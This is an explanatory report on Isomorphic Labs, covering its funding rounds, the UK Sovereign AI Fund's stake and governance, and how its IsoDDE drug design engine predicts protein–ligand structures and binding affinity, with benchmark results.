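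None of the seven named investors was a drug company or a specialist biotech fund, which is unusual for a company about to test drugs in people. Specialist funds employ scientists and doctors to judge whether laboratory results are likely to hold up in patients, so other investors often follow them. BioSpace noted in its May coverage of the round that biotech investors had become more cautious over the previous year and moved their money towards drugs at later stages of development.

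PitchBook's Ben Zercher told BioSpace that such rounds offer technology investors a way into biotech, while other companies concentrate on getting drugs to patients. He called this "probably a healthy split". On this view, technology investors fund a risky attempt to improve drug design in general without taking money away from companies with a particular drug to test.

Isomorphic presents itself the same way. Hassabis told Semafor that the company was not about "any one particular drug or one particular disease", and he told Bloomberg in November that he wanted a platform that could produce "hundreds of drugs a year". Technology investors are used to valuing companies like that, where one expensive system might produce many products. Biotech funds usually value each drug by its chance of approval and likely sales, which are hard to estimate before there are trial results.

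Many specialists may never have had the chance to invest, because Hassabis had avoided a long series of pitches, and most biotech funds are too small to supply more than a fraction of such a round. Their absence therefore doesn't show that they examined Isomorphic and turned it down. Isomorphic's announcement cited its partnerships with Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson as "significant validation" of its approach. Those drug companies have scientists who can judge its work, and they chose to pay for access to it on particular projects. But a partner can stop after one disappointing project, so its decision to sign is not a judgement on the value of the whole company.

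Zercher's split also becomes harder to maintain as Isomorphic approaches its first trial. From then on it will face the same questions as any other biotech company about doses, side effects and patient selection, and experience with software companies will help little in answering them. GV can supply some of the missing expertise, but GV belongs to Alphabet. Some specialists may have invested since May, because the Series C included "several other new investors" whom Isomorphic did not name.

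## The UK government's stake

The UK government bought its shares in Isomorphic through the Sovereign AI Fund, which was less than four weeks old when the company announced the Series B. MGX and Temasek are also state investors, but they invest worldwide, while the British fund is meant to help AI companies grow in the UK and stay there. Isomorphic was an odd choice for it because the company already had a very rich American owner.

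### How the fund works

The government launched the fund on 16 April 2026 with £500 million. The launch announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* (UK Government, 2026), compared the fund to a venture capital firm "with the muscle of the state behind it". The aim was to stop promising companies from leaving the UK as soon as they began to succeed.

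The fund's managers don't expect the UK to become self-sufficient in AI. Their strategy, Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), says the fund will concentrate on five areas in which British companies could lead the world: medical research, efficient computing, AI for science, new kinds of AI model, and AI governance and safety. Isomorphic clearly belongs in the first.

Companies can apply for free time on public supercomputers through an open competition. The government judges applications on strategic relevance, technical quality, potential to grow and need for computing power. When the fund buys shares, it acts more like an ordinary venture capital investor. It looks for companies in its priority areas and invests alongside private investors on market terms.

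In two written answers to Parliament on 22 May, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, explained who approves a purchase. According to *Sovereign AI Fund* (Narayan, 2026), an independent investment committee takes the vast majority of decisions on behalf of British Technology Investments Ltd (BTI), a government-owned company that makes the investments. The BTI board can decide exceptional cases.

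The second answer, Narayan's *Sovereign AI Fund: Public Appointments* (2026), adds that the fund's managing partner chairs the committee, which can approve investments up to a set limit that Narayan did not state. The managing partner must stay out of decisions that could involve a conflict of interest. The committee reports monthly to the BTI board and to a separate strategy board that oversees the whole programme. Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and risk appetite, and answer to Parliament for the fund.

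Neither answer mentions Isomorphic, so it isn't clear whether the committee approved that investment or the BTI board treated it as exceptional.

### What the fund offers besides money

Sovereign AI (2026) announced the Isomorphic investment and also promised the company access to the UK's largest AI supercomputers, visas and other "unique levers" of the state. The table lists the fund's general offer, with an estimate of how much each part would help Isomorphic. The contract figures come from *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (Global Government Forum, 2026), which described the government's plans in May.

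| Offer | Terms | Likely value to Isomorphic |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer time | Up to 1 million GPU hours per company, free | Low, since Alphabet has far more computing power |
| Visas | A decision within one working day; the first ten visas free | Moderate while it is hiring researchers from abroad |
| Research funding | Awards and contracts of up to £10 million | Low compared with $2.1 billion |
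| Government contracts | Planned research contracts of up to £5 million each, £96 million in total | Low, since it has no product to sell |
| Data and regulation | Help with access to public data and with new approaches to regulation | Possibly high, for modelling disease and running trials |

Most AI models run on a type of chip called a GPU. A million GPU hours would keep about 114 of these chips busy for a year, or all of Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, for just over a week. That much computing time could transform a start-up with ten employees, but Isomorphic's parent runs some of the largest data centres in the world.

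Health data could matter more. Sovereign AI's website lists population-scale data, clinical trial networks and a single national health system among the UK's advantages in medicine. Isomorphic will need patients for its trials, and by November it also wanted to build models of disease. But drug companies already run trials in NHS hospitals and use British research data without the government as a shareholder. Officials can help Isomorphic do more of this work in the UK whether or not the fund owns shares.

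### How much the government paid

The government announced the investment on the same day as the company did, in *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* (UK Government, 2026). It was the Sovereign AI fund's third purchase of shares. The first two were in Callosum, which makes software that lets different types of AI chip work together, and Ineffable Intelligence, which is developing algorithms meant to discover new knowledge instead of imitating human data. Six other companies had received supercomputer time.

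The government did not say how much it had paid for its Isomorphic shares. It said such figures were commercially sensitive and that its typical investment was "around £1-10 million", though every company's circumstances would differ. This range is no clue to the size of the Isomorphic deal, because the government attached the same note to its earlier announcement about Ineffable Intelligence, DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. (DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then ran the fund.)

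If the investment was a typical £10 million, or about $13.5 million at the exchange rate of the time, it made up 0.6% of the $2.1 billion round. It would have bought 0.09% of Isomorphic at a valuation of $15 billion and 0.07% at $20 billion, the two unconfirmed outside estimates. Even the fund's entire £500 million would have covered less than a third of the round and bought no more than 4.5% of the company.

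The true figure is unknown and could be higher. The main text of the fund's website gives the range as £1 million to £10 million, but the site's description for search engines gives an upper limit of £20 million.

The fund has since reportedly made a much larger investment. In November it joined a round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a British company that designs AI chips. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) puts Fractile's valuation at over £5 billion. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*, citing *The Telegraph*, puts the fund's own contribution at "hundreds of millions of pounds".

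That amount would be hard to fit into the fund's budget. At the launch, the government also announced £282 million to support AI companies' research and development. On 8 June, Narayan told Parliament that the fund, which had backing of around £500 million, combined share purchases with computing, research funding and other help. If the £282 million comes out of the £500 million, at most about £218 million was left for all share purchases. The autumn Budget added £140 million, which would make a large Fractile investment easier to afford. The reported sum may also include money from the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank that invested in Fractile at the same time.

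If the Fractile report is correct, the fund is willing to invest far more than £10 million in a company it considers important enough. The report is little help in estimating what the fund paid in May, when it was new and had a smaller budget.

### The case for the investment

Ministers want successful AI companies to be based in the UK, and Isomorphic is one of the best known there. Joséphine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, called Isomorphic one of the most consequential companies in the world and said it was "being built in Britain". The government expects jobs and growth to follow. But Isomorphic had been headquartered in London for five years before the fund bought any shares, and it completed its Series A without the fund's help.

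In his answer of 22 May, Narayan said the government would judge the fund partly on how well it grew and "anchored" important AI companies in the UK, and on whether it attracted private money to them. He gave no numerical targets. On either test, the fund seems to have made little difference at Isomorphic. An extra 0.6% would hardly have changed the company's growth, and Thrive was set to lead the round before the government announced its part.

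A second argument is that the public should share in the profits if AI makes some companies enormously valuable. The government's minister in the House of Lords said on 1 June that the fund would give the UK "a stake in a world economy transformed by AI", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). This is a sound reason for a state to own shares only if it owns enough of them.

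Suppose the fund paid £10 million in May. If the Series C valued Isomorphic at the reported $50 billion, those shares would now be worth £22.5 million to £30 million, depending on which estimate of the May valuation is right. That is an excellent six-month return on paper. If Isomorphic later became worth $500 billion, more than almost any drug company today, the shares would be worth at most £300 million, which the UK government spends in about two hours. They would be worth less if the company had issued more shares by then. If the work stayed in the UK, the country would probably gain far more from taxes on the company's staff and profits, which it would receive even without owning shares.

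Ministers also hope for influence. The minister told the Lords that sovereignty meant having the "capability, access and influence" to make sure technology served the UK's interests. The US International Trade Administration quotes the UK government describing sovereign AI as "about leverage, not control". On this view, the UK doesn't need to own its AI companies outright, as long as it is home to some that other countries can't do without.

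A 0.1% holding gives the government no influence in a shareholder vote, especially when one owner controls the company. Officials might still learn of Isomorphic's plans earlier, and its managers might be more willing to take their calls. That could help the UK when the company decides where to run a trial or open a laboratory. These benefits are plausible, but outsiders can't measure them, and a government can usually get a meeting with a large employer without owning shares in it.

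### The case against it

The most obvious objection is that Isomorphic did not need the money. Alphabet was spending £10 million about every 40 minutes on data centres and other capital projects, so it could easily have supplied whatever the fund paid.

The same £10 million could have been decisive for a small company without a wealthy parent company. The fund's strategy is to invest mostly in early-stage companies because its money can have an "outsized impact" there. By that standard Isomorphic was a poor choice, because it was five years old, had more than 300 employees and was completing one of the largest biotech funding rounds on record.

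A headline in The Stack, a technology news site, highlighted the mismatch between a "pre-seed to growth" fund and a company owned by Google. ("Pre-seed" is the earliest stage of investment, often before a company has a product.) The fund's rules allowed the investment because growth-stage companies are eligible. But in the press release about Isomorphic, the government described the fund as a bet on "promising early-stage AI companies", and the minister in the Lords described its purpose in similar terms three weeks later.

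In July, after backing Isomorphic, the government invested in CuspAI, a Cambridge company worth about £2 billion that uses AI to design materials. It also backed Fractile, which was worth more than twice as much, and younger companies such as the defence start-up Agon, which was raising a $70 million Series A. The government may have decided that a mixture is best. Large companies are less likely to fail completely, and investing alongside firms such as Thrive could help a new fund get into other sought-after rounds. This would be a reasonable defence of the Isomorphic investment, but ministers gave a different one.

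Alphabet's control is also hard to reconcile with the word "sovereign". In July, *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026) used freedom of information disclosures to show that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were US-owned. One member of the Lords feared that the UK was relying too much on "the powerful tech bros of America". The minister replied that the UK benefited from international suppliers and should concentrate on areas where it could develop its own advantage.

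That reply is more convincing about suppliers than about ownership. Britain can buy computing from an American company and still build up its own companies elsewhere. But if Isomorphic becomes one of those indispensable companies, Alphabet will decide how to use its position. The fund's strategy describes DeepMind as a British success, then states that companies have too often had to raise money abroad. Since Isomorphic grew out of DeepMind, the government has in effect bought back a very small part of a business that was sold to an American company twelve years ago.

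If the fund paid no more than £10 million, the investment was cheap and could be profitable. But ministers have given no good evidence that it changed anything about Isomorphic. The case for the investment would be stronger if the company later ran trials or opened laboratories in the UK that it would otherwise have placed elsewhere.

### Whether Isomorphic has to stay in the UK

Neither the government nor Isomorphic announced any condition requiring the company to stay in the UK. The government said all the companies the fund supports "have a meaningful presence" there and "are set to create jobs". That statement doesn't commit Isomorphic to a number of jobs, a level of spending or a London headquarters.

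On 1 June, a member of the Lords said British AI companies were being lost to foreign investors once they reached a certain size, and asked what the fund or the government would do to keep their headquarters in the UK. The minister agreed and listed public supercomputers, government purchasing and AI growth zones (areas set aside for data centres) as ways of making the country more attractive. The minister mentioned only these incentives and no contractual condition.

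The investment agreement could contain an undisclosed condition, such as a requirement that Isomorphic buy back the fund's shares if it moved its headquarters. But the fund says it invests on market terms, and private investors rarely care which country a company is in. An investor buying 0.6% of the round would also have little power to insist on an unusual clause, particularly when the company could easily do without its money.

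The government has stronger tools than ordinary shares. For example, it owns a special share in both Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, which limits foreign control however few ordinary shares it holds. A 2021 law also lets it block takeovers that threaten national security. Neither tool would help much with Isomorphic, which has been under foreign control since it began and could hire its next thousand people in another country without a takeover.

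Isomorphic is more likely to move work abroad gradually than to leave the UK suddenly. It already has offices in Switzerland and the United States, and could keep its London headquarters while running its trials and making its drugs elsewhere. If it separated from Alphabet and went public, the fund would have almost no say in whether it listed in London or New York. For now, its strongest ties to London are probably its staff and its closeness to Google DeepMind, and neither depends on the government's shareholding.

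### The Series C and a new department

The fund invested again in November, when Isomorphic Labs listed it among the existing investors taking part in the $5 billion Series C. Neither the company nor the fund has disclosed the amount. If the fund had paid £10 million in May, it would have needed only another £2.5 million to £3.3 million to keep the same percentage of the company, assuming the reported $50 billion valuation. It may therefore have taken part without becoming a large shareholder.

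By then DSIT, the department that set up the fund, no longer existed. On 22 July the government had announced that it would break up DSIT and divide its work among other departments. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Support for science and innovative companies went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The document does not mention the fund or BTI.

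The fund now appears to answer to the Cabinet Office, which issued the Fractile announcement jointly with the business department and the British Business Bank. Twelve days later, the Cabinet Office published the Agon announcement with Narayan, who had kept his job as AI minister. That second announcement, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), called the fund "a core component" of the government's sovereign AI objectives and said it would expand into AI for robotics and industry.

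## How the drug design engine works

Isomorphic Labs presented IsoDDE on 10 February 2026, three months before the Series B, in a web announcement and a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026). The two documents cover four tasks, which all involve predicting how molecules fit together. In the announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) called these a subset of the engine's capabilities.

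| Job | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-folding | A protein's sequence and a ligand's chemical formula | The position of every atom in both | A convincing but wrong position, especially for unfamiliar pockets and ligands |
| Antibody modelling | The sequences of an antibody and of the protein it grips | The shape of the two together | The antibody attached in the wrong place, or with its most variable loop misplaced |
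| Pocket finding | A protein's sequence alone | A ranking of its amino acids by how likely they are to touch a ligand | Missing pockets that open only when a ligand arrives |
| Affinity estimation | A protein and a ligand | How tightly the two bind | Putting similar molecules in the wrong order |

### What Isomorphic has disclosed

The technical report gives test results but explains very little about how the engine produces them. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Jaderberg said Isomorphic's models were "profoundly different" from other groups' efforts, but the company had no plans to explain how. He credited the results to a combination of computing power, data and algorithms, but nearly every AI model depends on these.

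Michael Schaarschmidt, the company's director of machine learning, said its training data included public data, synthetic data (in this field, often structures predicted by another model) and sources it would try to license. Outsiders don't know how much any private data helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the rival model Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was still making gains with public data.

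Jaderberg also told Scientific American that the company had built other versions of IsoDDE that use different data, including some for work with partners. The published results may therefore not describe the version chemists use on a particular drug.

Isomorphic helped to develop AlphaFold 3, so IsoDDE may extend it. In *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, the blogger amorehead called it an enhanced version of AlphaFold 3. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), by Aureka AI Research, offers some indirect support for this. It describes OpenDDE, an open model that is essentially AlphaFold 3 with a much larger central network and several additions. OpenDDE came close to IsoDDE's reported accuracy on antibodies, so a bigger AlphaFold 3 could produce some of IsoDDE's results, although Isomorphic may have achieved them another way.

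The explanations below describe how AlphaFold 3 predicts structures and how Boltz-2, an open model that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2025, estimates affinity. IsoDDE may carry out any of these steps differently.

### Folding a protein and a ligand together

AlphaFold 3 first divides the molecules into parts called tokens. Each amino acid in the protein is one token, and so is each non-hydrogen atom in the ligand. A protein of 300 amino acids and a drug with 30 non-hydrogen atoms make 330 tokens.

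Like AlphaFold 2, the program then builds a table of how the parts relate. In this example, the table has 108,900 entries, one for every pair of tokens. Each entry is a list of 128 numbers that record information such as how far apart the two parts probably are. (OpenDDE uses 384 numbers, so this part of the calculation takes about nine times as much computation.) The initial information comes from the ligand's chemical bonds and the sequences of related proteins.

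A network called the Pairformer refines the table in 48 stages. Its main operation works on three tokens at a time. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart, so the network uses the entries for the first two pairs to correct the entry for the third. Repeating this for every set of three tokens makes the table more consistent.

Next, the diffusion model turns the table into a structure. DeepMind and Isomorphic trained it by randomly shifting the atoms in experimentally solved structures and having it learn to put them back. It learned the overall arrangement of the molecules from large shifts and details such as bond lengths from small ones. To predict a new structure, the model starts with randomly placed atoms and repeatedly corrects their positions, using the table as a guide.

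Different random starts can give different structures, so users run the model many times. *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which OpenDDE takes 200 diffusion steps to make each structure and produces 50 structures for every pair of molecules. Another part of the network estimates how accurate each structure is, and the user usually looks at the one with the best score.

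This method has a weakness with new drugs. Related proteins give the network evolutionary clues to a protein's shape, but a newly invented molecule has no evolutionary history, so the network must rely on what it has learned from other ligands in other pockets. Several groups have found that AlphaFold 3 becomes less accurate as pockets differ more from its training examples, according to the interview *How a Google DeepMind spin off hunts hidden drug targets*. Drug designers call accuracy on unfamiliar molecules *generalisation*.

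Proteins can also change shape to fit around a ligand, which is called *induced fit*. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts only the shape that was common in its training data. Abramson and colleagues gave the example of cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins. Cereblon is open when empty and closes around a ligand, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. On one test, it also predicted the mirror image of the ligand in 4.4% of cases, even though its input specified the correct form. Isomorphic Labs showed examples in which IsoDDE predicted induced fit correctly, but did not explain what made this possible.

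Molecules move constantly at body temperature, so even a perfect prediction of a single structure doesn't show what other shapes the protein can adopt or how often it adopts them.

### How antibodies grip their targets

An antibody binds its target, called an antigen, mainly with six loops at the tips of its arms. One of them, CDR-H3, varies far more than the others in length and shape and often does much of the binding. Knowing the structure of one antibody therefore helps little in predicting this loop in another.

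The evolutionary clues are also weaker, because they can show where two proteins touch only if the proteins evolved together. Each person's immune system makes its own antibodies, often within weeks of an infection, so an antibody and its antigen did not evolve together. The model must predict the fit from the shapes and chemistry of the two surfaces.

It can fail by attaching the antibody to the wrong side of the antigen, or by finding the right place but getting the loops wrong. Errors in the loops may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know which part of a virus an antibody blocks, but they matter a great deal to a designer deciding which amino acid to change to make the antibody bind more tightly.

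Generating more candidate structures helps only if the model can identify the good ones. On one set of new antibody pairs, OpenDDE's highest-ranked structure was acceptable for 66% of pairs, but 80% had an acceptable structure among the candidates. *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* reports that IsoDDE also became more accurate with more attempts, up to 1,000 random starting points in the largest test. Its accuracy on an antibody therefore depends partly on how much computing power the company uses.

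### Finding pockets from the sequence alone

Small-molecule drugs usually sit in a pocket, a hollow in the protein's surface. Pocket finding is for when the team knows the protein but not where a drug could bind to it. It comes before co-folding, where the user already has a ligand in mind.

Older programs such as P2Rank use a protein's three-dimensional structure to score each area of its surface. IsoDDE needs only the protein's sequence to rank the amino acids most likely to touch a ligand. Isomorphic hasn't explained how IsoDDE does this.

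*Cryptic* pockets, which are closed until a ligand opens them, are the hardest to find. *OriDynamics* (2026), which presents a model of how biological molecules move, gives the cancer protein KRAS as an example. Drugs that block one mutant form of KRAS sit in a pocket that was not apparent in earlier structures of this protein family. Experimenters can look for such pockets by soaking protein crystals in solutions of very small molecules and using X-rays to see where the molecules stick, but this is slow and expensive. Isomorphic Labs said IsoDDE takes seconds and is nearly as accurate as this technique, although it did far worse on cryptic pockets than on others.

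The company again used cereblon as its main example. Drug designers had concentrated for 15 years on the pocket that holds thalidomide, until a 2026 study by Dippon and colleagues reported a second, cryptic pocket. Given only cereblon's sequence, IsoDDE identified both pockets. But Isomorphic already knew about them when it chose the example. Finding an unknown pocket and confirming it in the laboratory would be stronger evidence. The company has reportedly done this since, but it hasn't named the protein.

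Finding a pocket also doesn't guarantee a drug. A molecule can sit in one without changing what the protein does.

### Estimating how tightly a molecule binds

Chemists measure binding affinity with the *dissociation constant*, Kd, which is the concentration of free ligand at which half of the protein molecules have a ligand attached. A lower Kd means tighter binding. An early hit might have a Kd of 1 micromolar (a millionth of a mole per litre), and a finished drug might have a Kd of 1 nanomolar, a thousand times lower.

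Computer models often work with the energy of binding instead. The two are related by

ΔG = RT ln Kd

where ΔG is the change in free energy when the ligand binds, R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and Kd is in moles per litre. At room temperature RT is about 0.593 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), which gives these values:

| Kd | ΔG (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|
| 1 micromolar | −8.2 |
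| 100 nanomolar | −9.5 |
| 10 nanomolar | −10.9 |
| 1 nanomolar | −12.3 |

Each tenfold change in Kd changes the binding energy by 0.593 × ln 10, or about 1.4 kcal/mol. An error of 1 kcal/mol therefore puts Kd off by a factor of e^(1/0.593), or about 5.4. A molecule with a true Kd of 10 nanomolar could appear to have a Kd of about 2 nanomolar or 54 nanomolar. Chemists improving a drug often compare molecules whose Kd values differ by less than this factor, so an error that is small relative to the total energy can rank the molecules in the wrong order.

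To estimate affinity, Boltz-2 first co-folds the protein and ligand, much as AlphaFold 3 does. A second network then takes the predicted structure and the table entries that connect the ligand with the protein, and estimates both the probability that the molecule binds and how tightly it binds.

Its developers trained the second network on large public collections of laboratory measurements. These measurements are hard to combine because two laboratories working under different conditions can get different values for the same molecule. The developers therefore gave extra weight in training to differences between molecules in the same experiment, which are more reliable and closer to what a chemist wants to know.

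A model like this can score well without learning much about the binding pocket. It can learn that larger, greasier molecules tend to bind more tightly, or recognise a family of molecules from its training data. Both shortcuts stop working when chemists try something new.

Isomorphic Labs said IsoDDE predicts affinity without an experimental structure and can be more accurate than physics-based methods. The company did not say whether its models predict affinity from a co-folded structure, as Boltz-2 does, or in some other way.

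### How free energy perturbation works

The physics-based method that Isomorphic used for comparison, free energy perturbation (FEP), calculates the same energy by simulating how the atoms move. The program uses a set of equations for the forces between atoms and advances the simulation by about two femtoseconds at a time. (A femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second.)

A drug can stay in its pocket for seconds or hours, far too long to simulate directly. Chemists therefore usually compare two similar molecules, A and B, by gradually turning A into B inside the computer. They do this once in the protein and once in water. The difference between the two results shows how much better or worse B binds:

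ΔG(B) − ΔG(A) = ΔG(A→B in the protein) − ΔG(A→B in water)

This works because a change in free energy depends only on the starting and final states, so an impossible route between them gives the same answer as a real one. Suppose turning A into B raises the free energy by 3.0 kcal/mol in water but only 1.6 in the protein. The difference is −1.4 kcal/mol, so B binds about ten times as tightly as A.

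The basic formula for each change is

ΔG(A→B) = −RT ln ⟨exp(−(E_B − E_A)/RT)⟩

The program simulates A, takes many snapshots and calculates how the energy of each would change if B replaced A (E_B − E_A). The angle brackets mean an average over all the snapshots. If A and B are too different, almost none of A's snapshots suit B and the average is unreliable. Chemists therefore divide the change into small steps, using hybrids of the two molecules that could not exist in reality.

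This is why FEP is slow. With 12 steps in both settings and 5 nanoseconds of simulation per step, one comparison covers 120 nanoseconds. That requires calculating the forces on tens of thousands of atoms 60 million times, which typically takes several hours on a graphics chip. At six hours each, 30 comparisons would take one chip more than a week. A chemist must also prepare the simulation, usually from an experimental structure of the protein.

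FEP can also miss a slow change in the protein's shape, because the simulation ends before the change happens. Under good conditions, its errors are around 1 kcal/mol, which corresponds to a fivefold error in Kd. An AI model no more accurate than FEP would still be very useful if it gave an answer in seconds, because chemists could score thousands of molecules instead of a few dozen.

### The design cycle

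These predictions add a step to the chemists' usual cycle of making and testing variants. The team proposes molecules, scores them on a computer, chooses a few to make and test, then uses the results to decide what to propose next. A team might score 10,000 molecules and make 30. Making and testing each batch usually takes weeks.

Chemists often balance the properties a drug needs by looking for molecules on the *Pareto frontier*, where improving one property means making another worse. One such molecule might bind very tightly but dissolve poorly, while another does moderately well at both. The models can find the frontier, but someone still has to decide which compromise suits the disease and the patient.

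Picking only the molecules with the best scores also makes a model look better than it is, because errors inflate some of those scores. If the molecules' true binding energies and the model's errors each have a standard deviation of 1 kcal/mol, a molecule that scores 3 kcal/mol better than average will, on average, be only 1.5 kcal/mol better. It would bind about 13 times as tightly as the average molecule, rather than the roughly 160 times the model predicted. Laboratory tests reveal such mistakes, and the team can use the results to correct the model before the next round.

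It is unclear how much of this cycle Isomorphic has automated. In its job advertisement *Research Leader / Senior Research Investigator (Computational Drug Design), London*, the company sought computational chemists to lead the computer search for hits and to work with medicinal chemists on improving molecules until one could become a candidate. So people still direct the projects, even if the engine does much of the designing.

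### Generative models and agents

All four published tasks are predictions about proteins or about molecules that somebody has already chosen. A *generative* model instead takes a user's description of what a molecule should do and proposes one.

Isomorphic says it has such models but hasn't described them. In an interview with Isomorphic Labs (2025), Jaderberg said "push-button designs of molecules that would wow chemists" had become commonplace inside the company. He said many of them were completely new and had produced a response in biological tests, but gave no figures.

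One possible method is to use the same network for prediction and design. Design exercises made up to a fifth of the later stages of OpenDDE's training, although the current model focuses on predicting structures. A diffusion model can already turn random positions into a structure when given the list of atoms. For design, it must also determine what the new molecule is made of.

*Agents* are AI programs that decide which steps to take towards a goal and use other software to carry them out. Jaderberg discussed agents for science in 2025 on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, more than a year before Sequoia co-led the Series C. When Isomorphic Labs announced that round in November 2026, it said it was combining its models with "powerful proprietary agents" that reason about complex biological systems.

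凤凰网's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026) gives a more detailed account. It is an enthusiastic Chinese report on an article that Jaderberg wrote for the company's fifth anniversary. In its example, a designer tells the agent how a drug should act on a protein known only as Target D, how selective and soluble the drug should be, and how easily it should enter cells. The agent then searches for two to four days, trying many chemical frameworks at first and later concentrating on the most promising ones.

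According to the report, there are about 10^60 possible small molecules, and the engine searches this space in days. It can examine only a tiny part of the space. Even a program that scored a billion molecules a second would get through about 3.5 × 10^14 in four days, less than one in 10^45 of the total. The agent's success therefore depends on how well it chooses which molecules to examine. If the scoring models are wrong about an unfamiliar kind of molecule, the agent may spend days improving molecules that don't work.

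According to 凤凰网, the resulting molecules did better in laboratory tests than published ones that had taken human experts three to five years to develop. But its report doesn't name the target or give the measurements, and one successful example doesn't show how often the agent fails.

Google DeepMind has published a similar example. *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents to search for compounds and propose new versions of macrocycles, molecules built around a large ring of atoms. The new versions had more rigid rings, a common way to improve binding, because a molecule that already has the right shape loses less freedom of movement when it enters the pocket. Isomorphic has not said whether its agents resemble Google's.

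### What the models leave open

Isomorphic Labs says on its website that "a structure prediction is not a medicine". Even accurate predictions of structure and affinity leave out much of what happens when a person takes a drug.

The drug first has to reach its target and stay there long enough. If C is the concentration of free drug around the target, the drug occupies a fraction C ÷ (C + Kd) of the target molecules. Suppose two drugs each start at 90 nanomolar. The first has a Kd of 10 nanomolar, but the body removes half of it every two hours. The second has a Kd of 30 nanomolar, so it binds a third as tightly, but the body takes eight hours to remove half of it.

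| | Target occupied at the start | Target occupied after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter binding, faster removal | 90% | 36% |
| Weaker binding, slower removal | 75% | 60% |

The weaker binder could easily be the better drug. To predict whether it is, a model has to estimate how much of a pill passes through the gut wall, how quickly the liver breaks the drug down and how much of it sticks to proteins in the blood. The specification for Target D shows that Isomorphic's agent accounts for some related properties, such as solubility, but the company has published no test results for them.

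Toxicity is even harder to predict, because a drug can do harm through any of thousands of other proteins, or through a substance the body makes from it. The allergy drug terfenadine was safe for most people because the liver quickly converted it into another compound. Some antibiotics and antifungal drugs prevented this conversion, so terfenadine built up in the blood and blocked a heart channel called hERG, which could fatally disturb the heartbeat. The drug left the American market in 1998. An affinity model could have predicted that terfenadine would bind to hERG, but foreseeing the danger also required knowing what the liver would do and which other drugs patients would take.

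The target may also be wrong, as it seems to have been for Merck's drug verubecestat. The drug blocked an enzyme that helps make amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In a large trial it reduced amyloid in patients' spinal fluid by more than 60%, but their memory and thinking continued to decline, and by 2018 Merck had stopped testing it.

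## What the engine's test results show

Most of what outsiders know about IsoDDE's accuracy comes from Isomorphic's own tests, published in its technical report of 10 February 2026. The company later posted a second version of the report, which *OriDynamics* cites. The table shows results from the first version, as reported in the trade-press article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. Binding affinity results are in a separate table below.

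| Test | What it measures | IsoDDE | AlphaFold 3 | Other program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs N' Poses, least familiar pairs | Ligands in the right position | 50% | 23.3% | |
| FoldBench, proteins with ligands | Ligands in the right position | 76.0% | 64.9% | |
| FoldBench, antibodies with antigens | Antibodies in roughly the right position | 75.6% | 47.9% | |
| 334 new antibody–antigen pairs | Very accurate predictions | 39% | 17% | Boltz-2: 2% |
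| The same 334 pairs | CDR-H3 loop within 2 ångströms | 70% | 58% | Boltz-2: 43% |
| Pocket finding, all pockets | Quality of the ranking, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Pocket finding, cryptic pockets | Quality of the ranking, from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | | P2Rank: 0.10 |

IsoDDE had the best score in every test. How much that means for drug design depends largely on how closely the test molecules resembled those in its training data.

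### Why familiar molecules inflate a score

The public archive of protein structures is very repetitive. For example, it includes thousands of structures of kinases, a family of enzymes often involved in cancer, and most of the drugs in those structures sit in the same pocket. A model trained on them can correctly place a new kinase drug by putting it where similar drugs sit, without having learned anything that would help with a new kind of pocket.

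To keep a test fair, researchers usually use only structures that appeared after the model's training data ended. But laboratories keep publishing new structures of proteins that were already known, so many structures that meet the date limit are near-copies of ones in the training data.

A model's test score can depend more on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases than on the model's quality. A model that places 90% of familiar ligands correctly and 30% of unfamiliar ones would score 84% on a test in which nine tenths of the cases are familiar, and 60% on one in which half are.

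Peter Škrinjar and colleagues built Runs N' Poses in 2025 to deal with this problem. They collected about 2,600 protein–ligand structures published after the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3 and similar models. For each one, they searched the older structures for the closest match, comparing the pocket and the way the ligand sat in it, and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. They reported the models' accuracy for each band of similarity. A model that mostly reproduces its training examples does well in the top bands and badly in the lowest one, from 0 to 20.

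The bands measure similarity to older public structures. If a company also trained its model on private structures, a pair in the lowest band could still closely resemble the training data, and the benchmark would not show this.

### Ligands in unfamiliar pockets

Isomorphic's best-known claim, that IsoDDE "more than doubles" AlphaFold 3's accuracy, refers to this lowest band. The band is small, with 90 ligands in 83 structures when *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compared four other models on it. If Isomorphic also tested 90 ligands, its published percentages would correspond exactly to 45 correct placements for IsoDDE and 21 for AlphaFold 3.

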